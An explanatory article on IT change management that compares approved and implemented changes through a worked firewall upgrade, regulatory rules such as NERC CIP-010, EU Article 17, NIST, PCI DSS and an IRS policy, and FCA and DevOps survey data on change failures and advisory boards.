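# Differences between approved and implemented changes in IT change management

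## How an IT change is approved, carried out and reviewed

IT change management is the practice of controlling alterations to computer systems that are in use. Banks, power grid operators, telephone companies and most other large organisations require staff to get permission before they install software on a live system, swap its hardware or alter its settings. Some also check afterwards that the work matched the permission. Much of the vocabulary comes from ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services. ITIL 4, as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. Version 5 has since come out, but according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the guides to individual practices were initially unchanged, with updates planned for the second half of 2026.

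Approvers review a description of a change. An engineer carries out the work later, often at night, and it may not match that description. Any difference between the approved change and the implemented one is a divergence. In its *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021), NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "not uncommon" for staff to install patches, alter configurations or add and remove hardware without going through the approval process, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

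### One firewall upgrade, from request to closure

Take an invented bank with a pair of firewalls at its data centre. One filters all the traffic and the other stands ready to take over. The maker is ending support for release 11.0 of the software, which both firewalls run, and a network engineer wants to move them to 11.1. NIST lists nine steps from request to closure. The Institute of Internal Auditors, in the IIA's *IT Change Management*, lists ten. Job titles vary and steps overlap, but at the bank it might go like this:

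| Step | Who acts | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Network engineer | Change request with the reason, the devices affected, the tests and the way back |
| Risk classification | Change manager and a security analyst | Risk level and security assessment, attached to the request |
| Approval | Change advisory board, or a manager whom it advises | Decision, with names, date and any conditions |
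| Scheduling | Change manager | Calendar entry and the names of those who will do the work |
| Execution | A second network engineer, with a colleague watching | Ticked-off steps, command logs, the firewalls' own logs |
| Check | Someone who did not do the work | Test results |
| Closure | Change manager | Closed request and updated configuration records |

In a change request, the engineer describes a proposed change and asks for permission to make it. In a case study of a large Brazilian state company, de Andrade, Albuquerque and colleagues (2016), in *Change Management*, list the fields on the company's form: the purpose, the dates, the equipment affected, what depends on that equipment, the complexity of the change, the staff's experience with it, the tests already run and the plan for reversing it. The form has a field for further details but none specifically for the commands someone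 will type.

Those belong in a method of procedure, the written list of steps that the engineer will follow. The bank can copy most of its list from the maker's instructions, Palo Alto Networks' *Upgrade an HA Firewall Pair* (HA stands for high availability). Shortened, it comes to this:

1. Save a copy of each firewall's configuration somewhere else.
2. Switch off preemption on one firewall. Preemption returns the traffic automatically to the preferred unit when that unit recovers, which nobody wants halfway through an upgrade.
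3. Suspend the active firewall, so that traffic moves to its partner. This also proves that the switch-over works.
4. Install 11.1 on the suspended firewall, restart it and check that the two are in step.
5. Return it to service and wait for the configurations to synchronise.
6. Suspend the second firewall, upgrade it in the same way and return it to service.
7. Switch preemption back on.
8. Replace any security certificate that is too weak for the new release, then confirm that traffic is passing.

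Steps 7 and 8 are easy to forget. By then both firewalls are up, traffic is flowing and it is three in the morning.

The bank needs approvals and a date before anyone changes the firewalls. *Firmware change management*, by Fortinet, another firewall maker, recommends getting written approval from the owners of every affected system, not only from the firewall's owner. It also recommends freezing other configuration changes shortly before and after the upgrade. Days or weeks may pass between approval and execution, and if the firewall changes in that time, the approved method can be wrong.

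During the work, Fortinet advises engineers to follow the plan even when a new idea looks like an obvious improvement, because people judge badly under stress. It also recommends logging every command and all the output. Most of the steps in the Palo Alto Networks instructions are clicks in a web page, which a log of typed commands would not capture. For that kind of work, Fortinet suggests recording the screen on video.

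Fortinet advises checking an upgrade by running the same tests before and after it and watching the system for at least one business cycle, which may be a week or a quarter. Under NIST's process, the request stays open until someone has confirmed that the change was implemented without problems. Finally, the change manager updates the baseline, which is the recorded and approved configuration that staff can later compare with the live one.

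GitLab, a company that makes tools for software developers, publishes detailed change records. *Rebuild the zonal GKE cluster gprd-us-east1-c* (2025) covers the replacement of a group of servers behind its website. It names a technician and a reviewer, allows three hours, and lists each command beside a box to tick. It includes a warning that the change cannot be reversed once the old servers are gone. The technician ticked every step of the execution, but two boxes in the preparations stayed empty. One, for silencing alerts, applies only to changes that involve maintenance on a database host. The other is for a dry run (a rehearsal in which the commands change nothing), although the box for a test on GitLab's trial system is ticked. The checklist alone does not show whether someone skipped the dry run or thought it unnecessary.

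The same record shows that some details cannot be approved before the work starts. Nobody could know the new servers' network addresses until the servers existed, so the plan used placeholders. GitLab had the technician propose the real addresses during the work, as a separate edit with its own approval.

### Standard, normal, major and emergency changes

The firewall upgrade is a normal change, which means it is assessed and authorised before the work starts. A standard change is a low-risk, repetitive change that the organisation has authorised in advance. According to *Change types* by ServiceNow, which makes software for tracking change requests, standard changes do not go through peer approval or the board. At the bank, the weekly update to the firewalls' list of known threats might qualify as a standard change.

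An emergency change goes through a shortened approval because waiting would do more damage. If attackers were already exploiting a flaw in release 11.0, the bank would upgrade that night with one manager's approval and finish the paperwork the next day. The US tax agency's *Change Management Policy* (IRS, 2026) allows this only for serious incidents or to prevent significant disruption. Staff must file the request as soon as practicable and later complete any assessment they had no time for. At GitLab, the person on call handles emergencies, but configuration changes still go through the normal route, a tracked edit to a stored file.

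"Major" is a looser label, usually for a normal change with high risk or wide effects. The IRS requires extra review of major changes but doesn't include the word in its list of definitions. GitLab's *Change Management* instead numbers changes by criticality. Anything that takes the live site down is criticality 1. If staff can plan it ahead, it needs two weeks' notice. It also needs approval from a senior engineer or manager, preferably on another team, and a spoken go-ahead from the on-call engineer just before the work begins. At criticality 3, a colleague reviews the plan. Criticality 4 needs no approval, and the only example given is running existing code that alters live data. The process does not cover ordinary software releases.

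These categories make it harder to say whether a change was approved. For a standard change, someone approved a template in the past, and the engineer on duty decides whether the current job fits it. The IIA also describes blanket changes, where one master ticket covers a month or a quarter of changes to router settings or firewall rules. Such a change is approved in a sense, but the approval includes so little detail that it would be hard for the work to diverge from it.

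### What a change advisory board sees

A change advisory board (CAB) is a group that reviews change requests and advises on or decides their approval. NIST text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3 Mappings* gives "configuration control board" and "change advisory board" as alternative names for bodies that review and approve changes. In Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a US university's summary of ITIL 4, the board only offers expert advice on high-impact changes, and approval is decentralised to peer reviewers or automated tests.

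NIST accepts a board of two members for a small system, but an organisation may require at least three members, including the system's owner or security officer, for a critical one. Users and suppliers can attend without voting, and the IIA suggests that internal auditors do the same.

Board members see the request, the risk assessment, any test results, and the calendar. This is enough to catch a firewall upgrade scheduled for the last night of the financial quarter, or one with no way to reverse it. They do not inspect the firewall itself, and often they do not know how the work will be done. NIST notes that how staff will build and carry out a change "may not be known" when it is first proposed and reviewed, and that this can greatly alter the change's effect on security. NIST expects the board to review changes after implementation as well as before, but a board that meets weekly with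 a long agenda would have to rely on what the engineers wrote down.

Stricter review before approval can narrow the gap between the approved change and the implemented one. GitLab's *Platform Leadership Review Guidelines* require reviewers to confirm that someone has already run the identical steps on a trial system, and that an engineer who has never seen the change could reverse it from the written plan. Reviewers therefore check the method as well as the idea, but they still finish before the work begins.

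### Dual control

Dual control requires two people for an action, so that nobody can authorise it and carry it out alone. The common version separates roles. NIST calls for at least one authorised person independent of the requester to vet each change. The IIA tells auditors to check that nobody both authorised and implemented a change. The IRS goes further and assigns initiation, assessment, authorisation, implementation and validation to separate people or roles, with documented exceptions for emergencies.

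A bank can meet the common version of the requirement by having a manager approve the upgrade at 2 p.m. and an engineer carry it out alone at 2 a.m. the next day. Nobody else is then present to notice if the engineer suspends the wrong firewall.

The stricter version requires two qualified people to approve and implement the change, both with the skill to judge whether it correctly implements what others approved. It is an optional control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization* reproduces the wording. NIST suggests rotating the pairs, because two people who always work together could collude. Of the mechanisms described so far, this one most directly targets divergence during the work, but it requires a second skilled engineer on every shift.

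Neither version has much effect without access restrictions because, as NIST states, nothing then prevents someone from making changes outside the process. An engineer with a permanent administrator password can upgrade the firewalls on any night, regardless of the change calendar.

### What a post-implementation review asks

A post-implementation review is a check, after a change, of whether staff did it as planned and whether it had the intended effect. In practice, the effect tends to get more attention. The Brazilian company in the study by de Andrade and colleagues used a short form after each change. Its questions covered whether the change achieved its purpose, happened in the expected interval or caused an incident, whether anyone had to reverse it, and whether the documentation needed updating. The form had space for comments but no question about whether the engineer did what the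 request described.

Some guidance recommends comparing the implemented change with the plan. The IIA's checklist includes "the variance between the planned and implemented change" and whether staff followed the process. Fortinet tells engineers to write down every deviation from the plan, which it calls "planned-versus-actual". A handful of documents cannot show how many organisations follow this advice.

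Many changes get no full review. The IRS requires one only when a change fails, causes an incident, or counts as major or emergency. Every other change gets a validation, in which someone confirms that it ran successfully and achieved its purpose. That person should be independent of the implementer "where practicable". A routine upgrade that works therefore gets no full review, even if the engineer departed from the plan. The IRS also has its tracking system close any request that has been finished or awaiting review for more than 60 days, unless the process owner approves an exception. For emergency changes, this seems to conflict with another clause in the policy, which forbids closure before the review is complete.

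### Six things that ought to agree

"Was the change done as approved?" sounds like a comparison of two things. There are at least six. For the firewall they are:

- the intention: supported software on both units, with the same protection as before;
- the request: the description that the approvers read;
- the method of procedure: the steps that someone wrote out;
- the actions: what the engineer clicked and typed on the night;
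- the resulting state: the software and settings now on the two firewalls;
- the record: the closed request, the logs and the updated baseline.

Each check on a change makes a different comparison. The CAB compares the request with the intention. A second engineer at the keyboard can compare the actions with the method, and an auditor reading files mostly compares the record with the request. Software can scan the firewalls and compare their state with the baseline, which NIST considers the only practical way to monitor a large number of machines. Reconciliation compares the state with the request by matching changes found on live systems to approved requests, and approved requests to changes found. It would catch the most discrepancies, but it also needs good records of both.

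When a scan finds that a system doesn't match its baseline, one remedy NIST lists is to update the baseline to match the system. This can be right, as when an engineer made an approved change but forgot to document it. But if the change was wrong, updating the baseline makes the wrong setting the approved one, and later scans will not flag it.

### Six kinds of divergence

| Kind | The firewall upgrade | What fails to agree |
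|---|---|---|
| No approval at all | An engineer upgrades both firewalls on a quiet Tuesday without filing a request. | Actions, with no request behind them |
| Only part of the change made | The first firewall gets 11.1, time runs out and the second stays on 11.0. | Request and state |
| Wrong target or values | The engineer upgrades the pair at the backup site instead. | Request and actions |
| Steps faithfully followed but wrongly written | The method leaves out switching preemption back on, and the engineer follows every line. | Intention and method |
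| Change made but not recorded | Both firewalls run 11.1, but the baseline still has them on 11.0. | State and record |
| System altered between approval and execution | After the approval a colleague installs an old, weak certificate, which the method does not cover. | Method and the system it was written for |

The first kind is an unauthorised change, one that no approval covers. This includes extra work done during an approved change. If an engineer does the upgrade correctly but also deletes an old rule that looked redundant, the deletion is unauthorised.

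When the written steps contain a mistake, whether the work diverged from the approved change depends on what the approvers approved. If they read only the request, they approved an upgrade that would leave the firewalls otherwise unchanged, and the work diverged from that. If they approved the method line by line, they approved the mistake too, and the engineer did exactly what was approved. Two auditors could count the same work differently, and any figure for how often changes diverge depends on which document the counter treats as the approval.

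### Success is a separate question

Organisations count successful changes, but these counts depend little on whether a change was implemented as approved. The IIA defines the success rate as the share of changes that caused no outage, no impairment of service and no unplanned work. At the Brazilian company, a change counted as successful if it finished on time and reached its goal. De Andrade and colleagues report 200 requests there in the first half of 2015, of which 17 failed. Their figures do not show how many of the other 183 were implemented as approved.

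A change can easily succeed while departing from the approved plan. Suppose the engineer notices during the work that the plan suspends the wrong firewall first, and suspends them in the right order instead. The upgrade works because of that departure. Fortinet would probably have advised stopping and reversing the work, which is generally safer, but the bank would have lost a night.

A change can also match its approval and still fail. For example, everyone might follow an approved and accurate method, but the new release has a fault that cuts off the bank's video calls. Reviewers would find nothing wrong if they looked only for departures from the plan, and they might blame an engineer who did everything correctly if they looked only at the outage.

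Some deviations from an approved change do no harm until much later. Suppose the second firewall did stay on 11.0. Traffic flows, the tests pass and someone closes the request as successful. Next year another engineer starts upgrading the pair to 11.2, beginning with the first firewall. According to Palo Alto Networks, when two partners are two or more feature releases apart, the firewall on the older release goes into a suspended state. The bank now has no standby, and anyone looking for the cause will probably begin with the change made that night.

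## What regulated operators must check before and after a change

Much of the bank's procedure so far comes from voluntary guidance. Grid operators, EU financial firms, US federal agencies and companies that handle card payments must also follow binding rules, which contain two kinds of duty. A duty to approve requires someone with authority to agree to a change. A duty to compare requires someone to examine the system afterwards and compare what they find with an earlier state of the system, a security requirement or the request. Only a comparison with the request would directly show that an engineer departed from what the approvers agreed to.

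CIP-010, the North American grid's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standard for configuration changes, is unusually specific about what operators must compare and how often.

### Which version of CIP-010 applies

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the high-voltage grid, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them. Version 4 of one standard, CIP-010, took effect on 1 October 2022, according to the version history in version 5, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments*. FERC approved version 5 on 19 March 2026 in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), but operators don't have to follow it yet.

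Under NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024), version 5 becomes compulsory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that starts at least 24 months after the order takes effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026, which makes the start date 1 July 2028. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, gives the same start date in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), as does the Ontario grid operator, IESO, in *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026). The Troutman article incorrectly gives 1 April 2028, which is less than 24 months after the order takes effect.

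Operators may switch early on one of three dates. By the same calculation, the first is 1 January 2027, so all operators must still follow version 4 in December 2026.

### What version 4 requires

Operators sort the computer systems that run the grid into high, medium and low impact, according to the damage that their failure or misuse could do. The high-impact group consists of large control centres, and the medium group includes smaller control centres, big power stations and important substations. CIP-010 does not cover low-impact systems. For the other two groups, most of its requirements also apply to supporting equipment: firewalls and other devices that control or monitor electronic access, physical access control systems such as badge readers, and other computers inside the same protected network.

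For all of these, version 4 requires a baseline. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), in which the drafters of version 5 explain what they changed, describes its five elements:

- the operating system, or the firmware if there is no separate operating system;
- installed commercial or open-source software;
- custom software;
- network ports that are open;
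- security patches.

If the bank's two firewalls were in a utility's control centre, the baseline for each might list release 11.0, no added applications, no custom scripts, two ports open for administrators, and the latest patch applied. The baseline does not include the rules about which traffic may pass through the firewall.

The operator must authorise and document any change that deviates from the baseline, even if the change goes exactly to plan. For example, an upgrade from version 11.0 to 11.1 is a deviation because the old baseline lists 11.0.

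The authorisation clause in CIP-010 sets no deadline in version 4 or version 5. Read strictly, the standard therefore requires approval, but not always before the change. NERC explains that the drafters deliberately left a deadline out of version 5 so that operators can make urgent changes to keep the grid running without breaking the standard. Someone must still authorise those changes afterwards.

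Before a change, staff must also identify which security controls it could affect. Before installing software on high- or medium-impact systems, they must verify who supplied it and that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier offers a way to do so. For high-impact systems, they must also test the change beforehand, where technically feasible, and record how the test environment differed from the live one.

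Once the change is complete, the operator has 30 days to update the baseline. Staff must also verify that the change has not weakened the controls they identified, and document the result. Those controls come from two related standards, CIP-005, which covers the boundary of the protected network, and CIP-007, which covers areas such as ports, passwords and malware protection. After the firewall upgrade, a tester might try to reach the control centre's servers from outside and confirm that the firewall blocks and logs the attempt. This checks the live system as well as its paperwork, but against the security requirements rather than the approved change, so both pairs of firewalls could pass even if the engineer had upgraded the wrong pair.

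Lastly, the operator must check for changes to the baseline at least once every 35 days, and must document and investigate any unauthorised ones. Deciding whether a change was unauthorised requires looking for an approval that covers it, so this check reconciles the live system with the requests in one direction only. CIP-010 does not require operators to start from the approved requests and check whether each change was made.

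Suppose time runs out during the upgrade and the second firewall stays on 11.0. A search for changes finds none on that firewall. If staff updated the baseline by copying "11.1" from the ticket, the next comparison will show a mismatch. If they copied the release number from the firewall, the baseline will match and the comparison won't reveal the unfinished upgrade.

The search also covers fewer systems than the duty to authorise. It applies to high-impact systems, their electronic access devices and the other computers on their protected networks, but not to badge systems or any medium-impact systems. An unauthorised change at a major substation could therefore go undetected until the next vulnerability assessment, which is due every 15 months and which the operator may do on paper. Even at a large control centre, an operator who takes one snapshot a month can miss a setting that someone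 alters on the 3rd and restores on the 10th.

### What version 5 changes

The drafters rewrote CIP-010 to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs many software-made computers. Some of these are stored as files until they are needed, then patch themselves as they start up. Keeping an accurate list of what each one contains takes a lot of work and, in the drafters' view, is largely irrelevant. NERC argues that updating a baseline within 30 days "is not a security objective" and that the old wording led operators to focus on documenting past changes. Version 5 drops both the compulsory baseline and the 30-day update. Operators may keep their baselines, and the drafters expect many to continue using them to detect unauthorised changes.

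Under the new test, operators must authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a security control serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. This includes a new password policy and now firewall rules, but not a user's new password. The operator defines which controls are in scope. NERC's examples of acceptable evidence include change records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, so one approval may cover changes that nobody has yet described individually.

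The check after a change is also simpler. Before closing the change, the operator must verify that the altered controls still work. It no longer has to predict which controls the change might affect, because the drafters argue that prediction is impossible when machines repair themselves at start-up. That seems fair for those machines. When an engineer works by hand, though, the prediction gave the checker a list written before the work began. Without that list, the checker has to know which controls changed, and is least likely to know about an accidental alteration. The drafters do expect some wider checks, such as verifying that a newly installed patch has not opened unnecessary ports.

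The 35-day search remains, still without medium-impact systems, but it covers more kinds of setting. The seven categories are:

- network accessibility;
- the sharing of processors and memory between virtual machines;
- software and patches;
- malware protection;
- security logging and alerts;
- authentication methods;
- the enabling or disabling of accounts.

An operator needs to monitor only one control in each category. This requirement covers only controls that serve CIP-007, so it excludes the network boundary under CIP-005. Version 5 therefore requires authorisation for some changes that it does not require operators to look for.

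Version 5 also makes an exception for systems that can't do the required monitoring. FERC disliked this exception because operators could decide for themselves when to use it, and regulators would learn of it only if an audit found it. Under the older process, operators had to apply for permission. FERC accepted that the old process was slow and approved the new wording, but it ordered NERC to write criteria for using the exception, collect a report from every operator who relies on it, and submit annual totals. The criteria must be ready in time for the early adopters.

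### Banks, federal agencies and card data

For financial firms in the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds detail to the EU resilience act. Its Article 17, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters. Firms must verify that security requirements have been met, and must keep the function that approves changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. This wording allows the same engineer to request and implement a change, which the IRS policy would normally forbid.

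Article 17 also requires firms to document the purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome of each change, and to have a way of abandoning or reversing it. They need safeguards for emergency changes, and must document, reassess and approve these changes after making them.

The act itself requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change "in a controlled manner". Article 17 leaves open how much "verify" requires, so a strict supervisor could read it as a duty to compare the finished work with the approved request, while a lenient one could accept a note that the system came back up.

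US federal agencies use NIST's catalogue of security controls. Control CM-3 requires them to decide which changes need control, review and approve those changes with security and privacy in mind, record the decisions, and implement what they approved. They must also "monitor and review" activities related to these changes, which could mean anything from a monthly meeting to a line-by-line inspection. For more sensitive systems, an addition to a related control, CM-4, requires agencies to check after a change that the affected security controls still work.

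CM-5 requires agencies to define and enforce restrictions on who can alter a system. This makes unauthorised changes harder but does not provide a check on authorised ones. Two optional additions are more relevant to divergence. One is a regular review of changes for unauthorised ones, and the other is the stricter version of dual control, which NIST calls dual authorisation. NIST's standard selections for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems include neither.

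Banks and merchants that handle card data must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card companies enforce through contracts. Version 4.0.1 (2024) requires each change to have a stated reason, a description, an assessment of its effect on security, a documented approval, tests and a way to reverse it. After a significant change, the organisation must confirm that every applicable PCI DSS requirement is in place on the new or changed systems.

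PCI DSS also requires a mechanism that alerts staff to unauthorised modification of critical files and compares those files at least once a week. This is five times as often as the search required for the grid, though it covers files rather than a whole configuration. The mechanism usually compares a file with an earlier version of itself, which can show that the file changed on Tuesday night. A person or another program then has to consult the request to learn whether that was the change approved for that night.

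### The IRS policy as a worked example

The IRS policy of June 2026 is an example of how an agency may apply such general requirements. It is stricter than CIP-010 about timing because nobody may implement a change without documented authorisation. Authorisation is faster in an emergency but still compulsory. Staff may make changes only in approved time windows, except in an emergency, and must have a tested way to reverse each change.

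After the change, staff must add the implementation details and validation results to the record. Where practicable, someone independent of the implementer closes it. A careful closer could compare the implementation details with the original request. The IRS policy requires records to be complete, accurate and traceable, but does not make that comparison a condition for closure.

The IRS change policy requires "approved" change requests to result in updates to the baseline, but it sets no deadline. A clerk who followed this wording literally would update the baseline from the approval, not from the system. If the engineer had done something else, the baseline would then describe a system that doesn't exist. A later scan could expose the difference, but the change policy itself doesn't require one. The IRS has a separate policy on configuration management.

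### Approval and comparison side by side

| Rule | Approval | Check after the change | What the check compares the system with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4, in force | Required for changes to the baseline, with no deadline | Affected controls after each change; search every 35 days on high-impact systems | Security requirements; the baseline |
| CIP-010-5, from July 2028 | Required for changes that alter security controls, with no deadline | Altered controls after each change; search of seven categories every 35 days on high-impact systems | Security requirements; a reference that the operator chooses |
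| EU Article 17 | Required from an independent function; can follow an emergency change | Verification, with little detail | Security requirements; otherwise unspecified |
| NIST CM-3 and CM-5 | Required beforehand | Monitoring and review of change activities | Unspecified; the approved change, if the agency adopts dual authorisation |
| PCI DSS | Required beforehand | Security requirements after significant changes; critical files every week | The standard's own requirements; earlier versions of the files |
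| IRS policy | Required beforehand from someone independent | Validation of every change; fuller review of some | The intended outcome |

All six require approval and some kind of check afterwards. Only NIST's optional control explicitly has people judge whether the work matches what others approved, and they do so while making the change.

### A complete ticket for different work

Suppose the two firewalls protect a high-impact control centre under version 4. A manager authorises a request to upgrade both from 11.0 to 11.1 and change nothing else. Staff test the new release on a spare firewall, confirm that the software came from the maker and list the security controls the upgrade could affect. On the night of the change, the engineer installs 11.1 on both firewalls but also deletes an old rule that let a backup site connect, thinking it was no longer needed.

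The file for this change will look in good order, with an authorisation, test results and proof of where the software came from. The baseline shows 11.1 and is dated within the 30 days. A tester has correctly recorded that the firewalls still block outside traffic, because deleting a permission only makes a firewall stricter. At the next search, staff find a new release on both units and a ticket that explains it. They have met every change duty in CIP-010-4, but nobody has compared the firewalls' rules with the words "alter nothing else", so the utility will discover the deleted permission only when it needs the backup site.

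Deleting the firewall rule would violate version 5 of the standard, because the rule is a security control and nobody authorised the change. The compulsory search could still miss the deletion, because the rule is part of the network boundary, which the search does not have to cover.

NERC says CIP-010 is meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes that could let an attacker destabilise the grid. Half-finished upgrades and mistaken deletions are relevant to that purpose mainly when they weaken security. A general duty to compare each change with its request would take a good deal more work, because someone would have to write requests precise enough to compare.

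Under the payment card rules, the weekly comparison would reveal a change to the firewall's configuration if that configuration were among the critical files. But an analyst who received the alert the morning after an approved firewall upgrade could reasonably close it by quoting the ticket number. To spot the deleted rule, the analyst would need to know which lines the upgrade should have altered, and a request that reads "upgrade to 11.1" does not list them.

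## Supervisory data and surveys on approval and failure rates

A firm can follow all of these rules and still not know how often its approved changes go wrong. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gathered data on about a million changes that a sample of firms made in 2019, and published its findings in February 2021 as *Implementing Technology Change*. The other large body of evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment, a programme that surveys people who write software and people who run it. DevOps is the practice of having those two groups work closely together.

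Two findings that critics of change advisory boards cite together are weaker evidence against the boards than the critics suggest. The FCA found that boards approve nearly every major change they review, and the DevOps research programme found no evidence that approval from outside the team reduces failures.

### What the FCA counted

The FCA combined the firms' change data with a questionnaire about their practices, a confidential questionnaire for company boards and workshops, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Most of the figures are in two other law firms' accounts, Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) and Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*.

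| What the FCA measured | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that led to an incident | 1.6% (13,767 incidents) | All changes |
| Major changes that led to an incident | 3.8% (2,600 incidents) | Major changes |
| Emergency changes that led to an incident | 1.5% | Emergency changes |
| Change-related incidents that affected customers | 14% | Incidents caused by changes |
| Customer-facing incidents that began with a change | 7.4% | All customer-facing incidents |
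| High-severity incidents that began with a change | 24% | All incidents that firms rated high-severity |
| Major changes that boards approved | Over 90% | Major changes that boards reviewed |

Sources disagree on the size of the sample. Most put it at over one million changes, but Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) gives "nearly a million". If 13,767 incidents are 1.6% of the changes, there were about 860,000 changes, or at most 890,000 allowing for rounding. Two other figures together give a similar total. Pinsent Masons reports around 80 customer-facing incidents per firm, which implies about 24 firms. At the average of 35,000 changes per firm given in FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*, those firms would have made about 840,000 changes.

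Perhaps a few firms supplied change data but no usable incident data. Simmons & Simmons also mentions 20,000 incidents resulting from change, which is hard to reconcile with 13,767. Whichever totals are right, the overall rate is between about 1.4% and 2.3%.

Major changes failed more than twice as often as changes in general. The 3.8% is the share of major changes that led to an incident, though FinTech Futures misreads it as the share of failures that came from major changes. The counts imply about 68,000 major changes, which made up roughly 8% of all changes and caused 19% of the incidents. Workshop participants blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller ones. Each firm decided for itself which changes to call major, as the review passage quoted in The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change* shows. The same firewall upgrade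 could therefore be major at one bank and normal at another.

Emergency changes led to incidents slightly less often than changes overall, despite their shortened approval. This does not establish that shorter approval is safer. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that the figure may be low because an incident is already open. In the second case, staff may record any new damage from a hurried fix under the existing incident, which makes the emergency change look harmless in the statistics.

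Changes caused only a small share of the incidents that customers noticed, but a much larger share of the severe ones. This weakens the claim in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021) that change failures are the most common cause of incidents reported to the regulator. Theia (2021) more cautiously calls them "one of the top causes" and reports that failed IT changes caused 20% of the operational incidents that firms reported between October 2017 and September 2018. The 20% and the later 24% don't show a trend, because the 24% is a share of high-severity incidents rather than of reported incidents.

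Firms may also have missed or left out some incidents. In 2018 Megan Butler, then the FCA's head of supervision, thought under-reporting was probably still a problem (Insurance Journal, 2018). She also linked many incidents to banks' "over-confidence bias" about their ability to manage major IT changes.

Suppliers' changes are a bigger gap in the data. Outside teams did about 30% of the sampled firms' development work, but most firms did not track third parties' changes. Third parties accounted for 18% of the IT failures that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and changes caused 22% of those third-party failures. About 4% of all reported failures therefore came from changes that the affected firm may never have seen or approved.

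### Boards that approve nearly everything

FinTech Futures gives the approval rate of change advisory boards (CABs) as 93%. At some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019. Johnston quotes the FCA as writing that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism".

Osborne Clarke went further, seeing a tendency towards rubber-stamping and questioning the competence of board members. Most firms had told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes, but Osborne Clarke suspects they were overconfident. Johnston calls the boards "risk theatre", though he was writing for Kosli, which sells an alternative to them, software that automates change control.

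A high approval rate is weak evidence for any of this, because most major changes go well. Suppose an average board approves 93 of 100 major changes. At the FCA's rate of 3.8%, three or four of those lead to an incident. A board that could see the future would have approved the other 89 or 90, plus any of the seven rejected changes that would have been harmless. Its approval rate would be between 89% and 97%, and the real boards' rate is in the middle of that range. The real boards may well have rejected the wrong seven, but nobody can tell from the approval rate.

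The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. If a firm made 35,000 changes in a year and 8% of them were major, its board would have had up to 2,800 to consider, and it is hard to believe that all of them were ready. At a small firm with 30 major changes, a year without a rejection would not be surprising.

Even at a large firm, though, someone may stop weak requests before they reach the board. Suppose the bank's engineer asks to upgrade the firewalls but leaves out the plan for reversing the work. The change manager sends the request back, the engineer adds the plan, and the board approves it. The bank's statistics show one approval and no rejections. An engineer who knows the board will ask for this plan may include it from the start, in which case there isn't even a returned request to record.

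The board can also alter a change while approving it. If it moves an upgrade away from the last night of the quarter, for example, the decision still counts as an approval. The FCA made a similar point when it suggested, as Simmons & Simmons reports, that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. An air traffic controller lets almost every aircraft take off, but decides when. Firms agreed that dependence on other projects was the most consistent risk factor in high-risk projects, so boards have plenty of scheduling to coordinate, though this doesn't show whether they do it well.

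The higher failure rate of major changes is weak evidence against review boards, because firms send them the changes most likely to cause trouble. A fair test would compare similar changes with and without a board's review, or at least count the requests that engineers withdrew, rewrote or rescheduled because of a review.

The FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. This mildly supports formal control in general, but "governance" covers much more than a weekly meeting, and firms with long-standing arrangements may also have stable systems and experienced staff.

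On balance, the FCA's data give no good reason to think either that boards prevent many failures or that they prevent none. Workshop participants proposed choosing board members more carefully so that somebody checks the requests thoroughly, so they apparently thought the boards were worth improving.

### What the DevOps surveys found

The DevOps research programme comes closer to a fair test, because it can compare organisations that use outside approval with those that don't. Its main findings on the subject are in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people. It covered two kinds of approval process. The "heavyweight" kind requires an outside body, such as a CAB, or a senior manager to approve significant changes. In the other kind, team members clearly understand what it takes to get a change accepted.

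Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest of the four performance groups. The researchers also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate and found no evidence that it was. They recommend having a teammate review each change during development and using automated tests to catch mistakes.

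The researchers identified low performers by four measures: how often teams release software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of their changes fail. A team that waits two weeks for a board meeting will score worse on the second measure almost by definition, so part of the 2.6 figure reflects the delay itself.

The finding about failures matters most to a bank or a grid operator, but the survey measured failures only coarsely. Respondents estimated the share of changes to their main application that degraded the service and needed a repair. They chose from bands, and the lowest was 0 to 15%. All the FCA's failure rates fall inside that band. If a board had cut a firm's failure rate from 10% to 2%, the firm's answer would not have changed.

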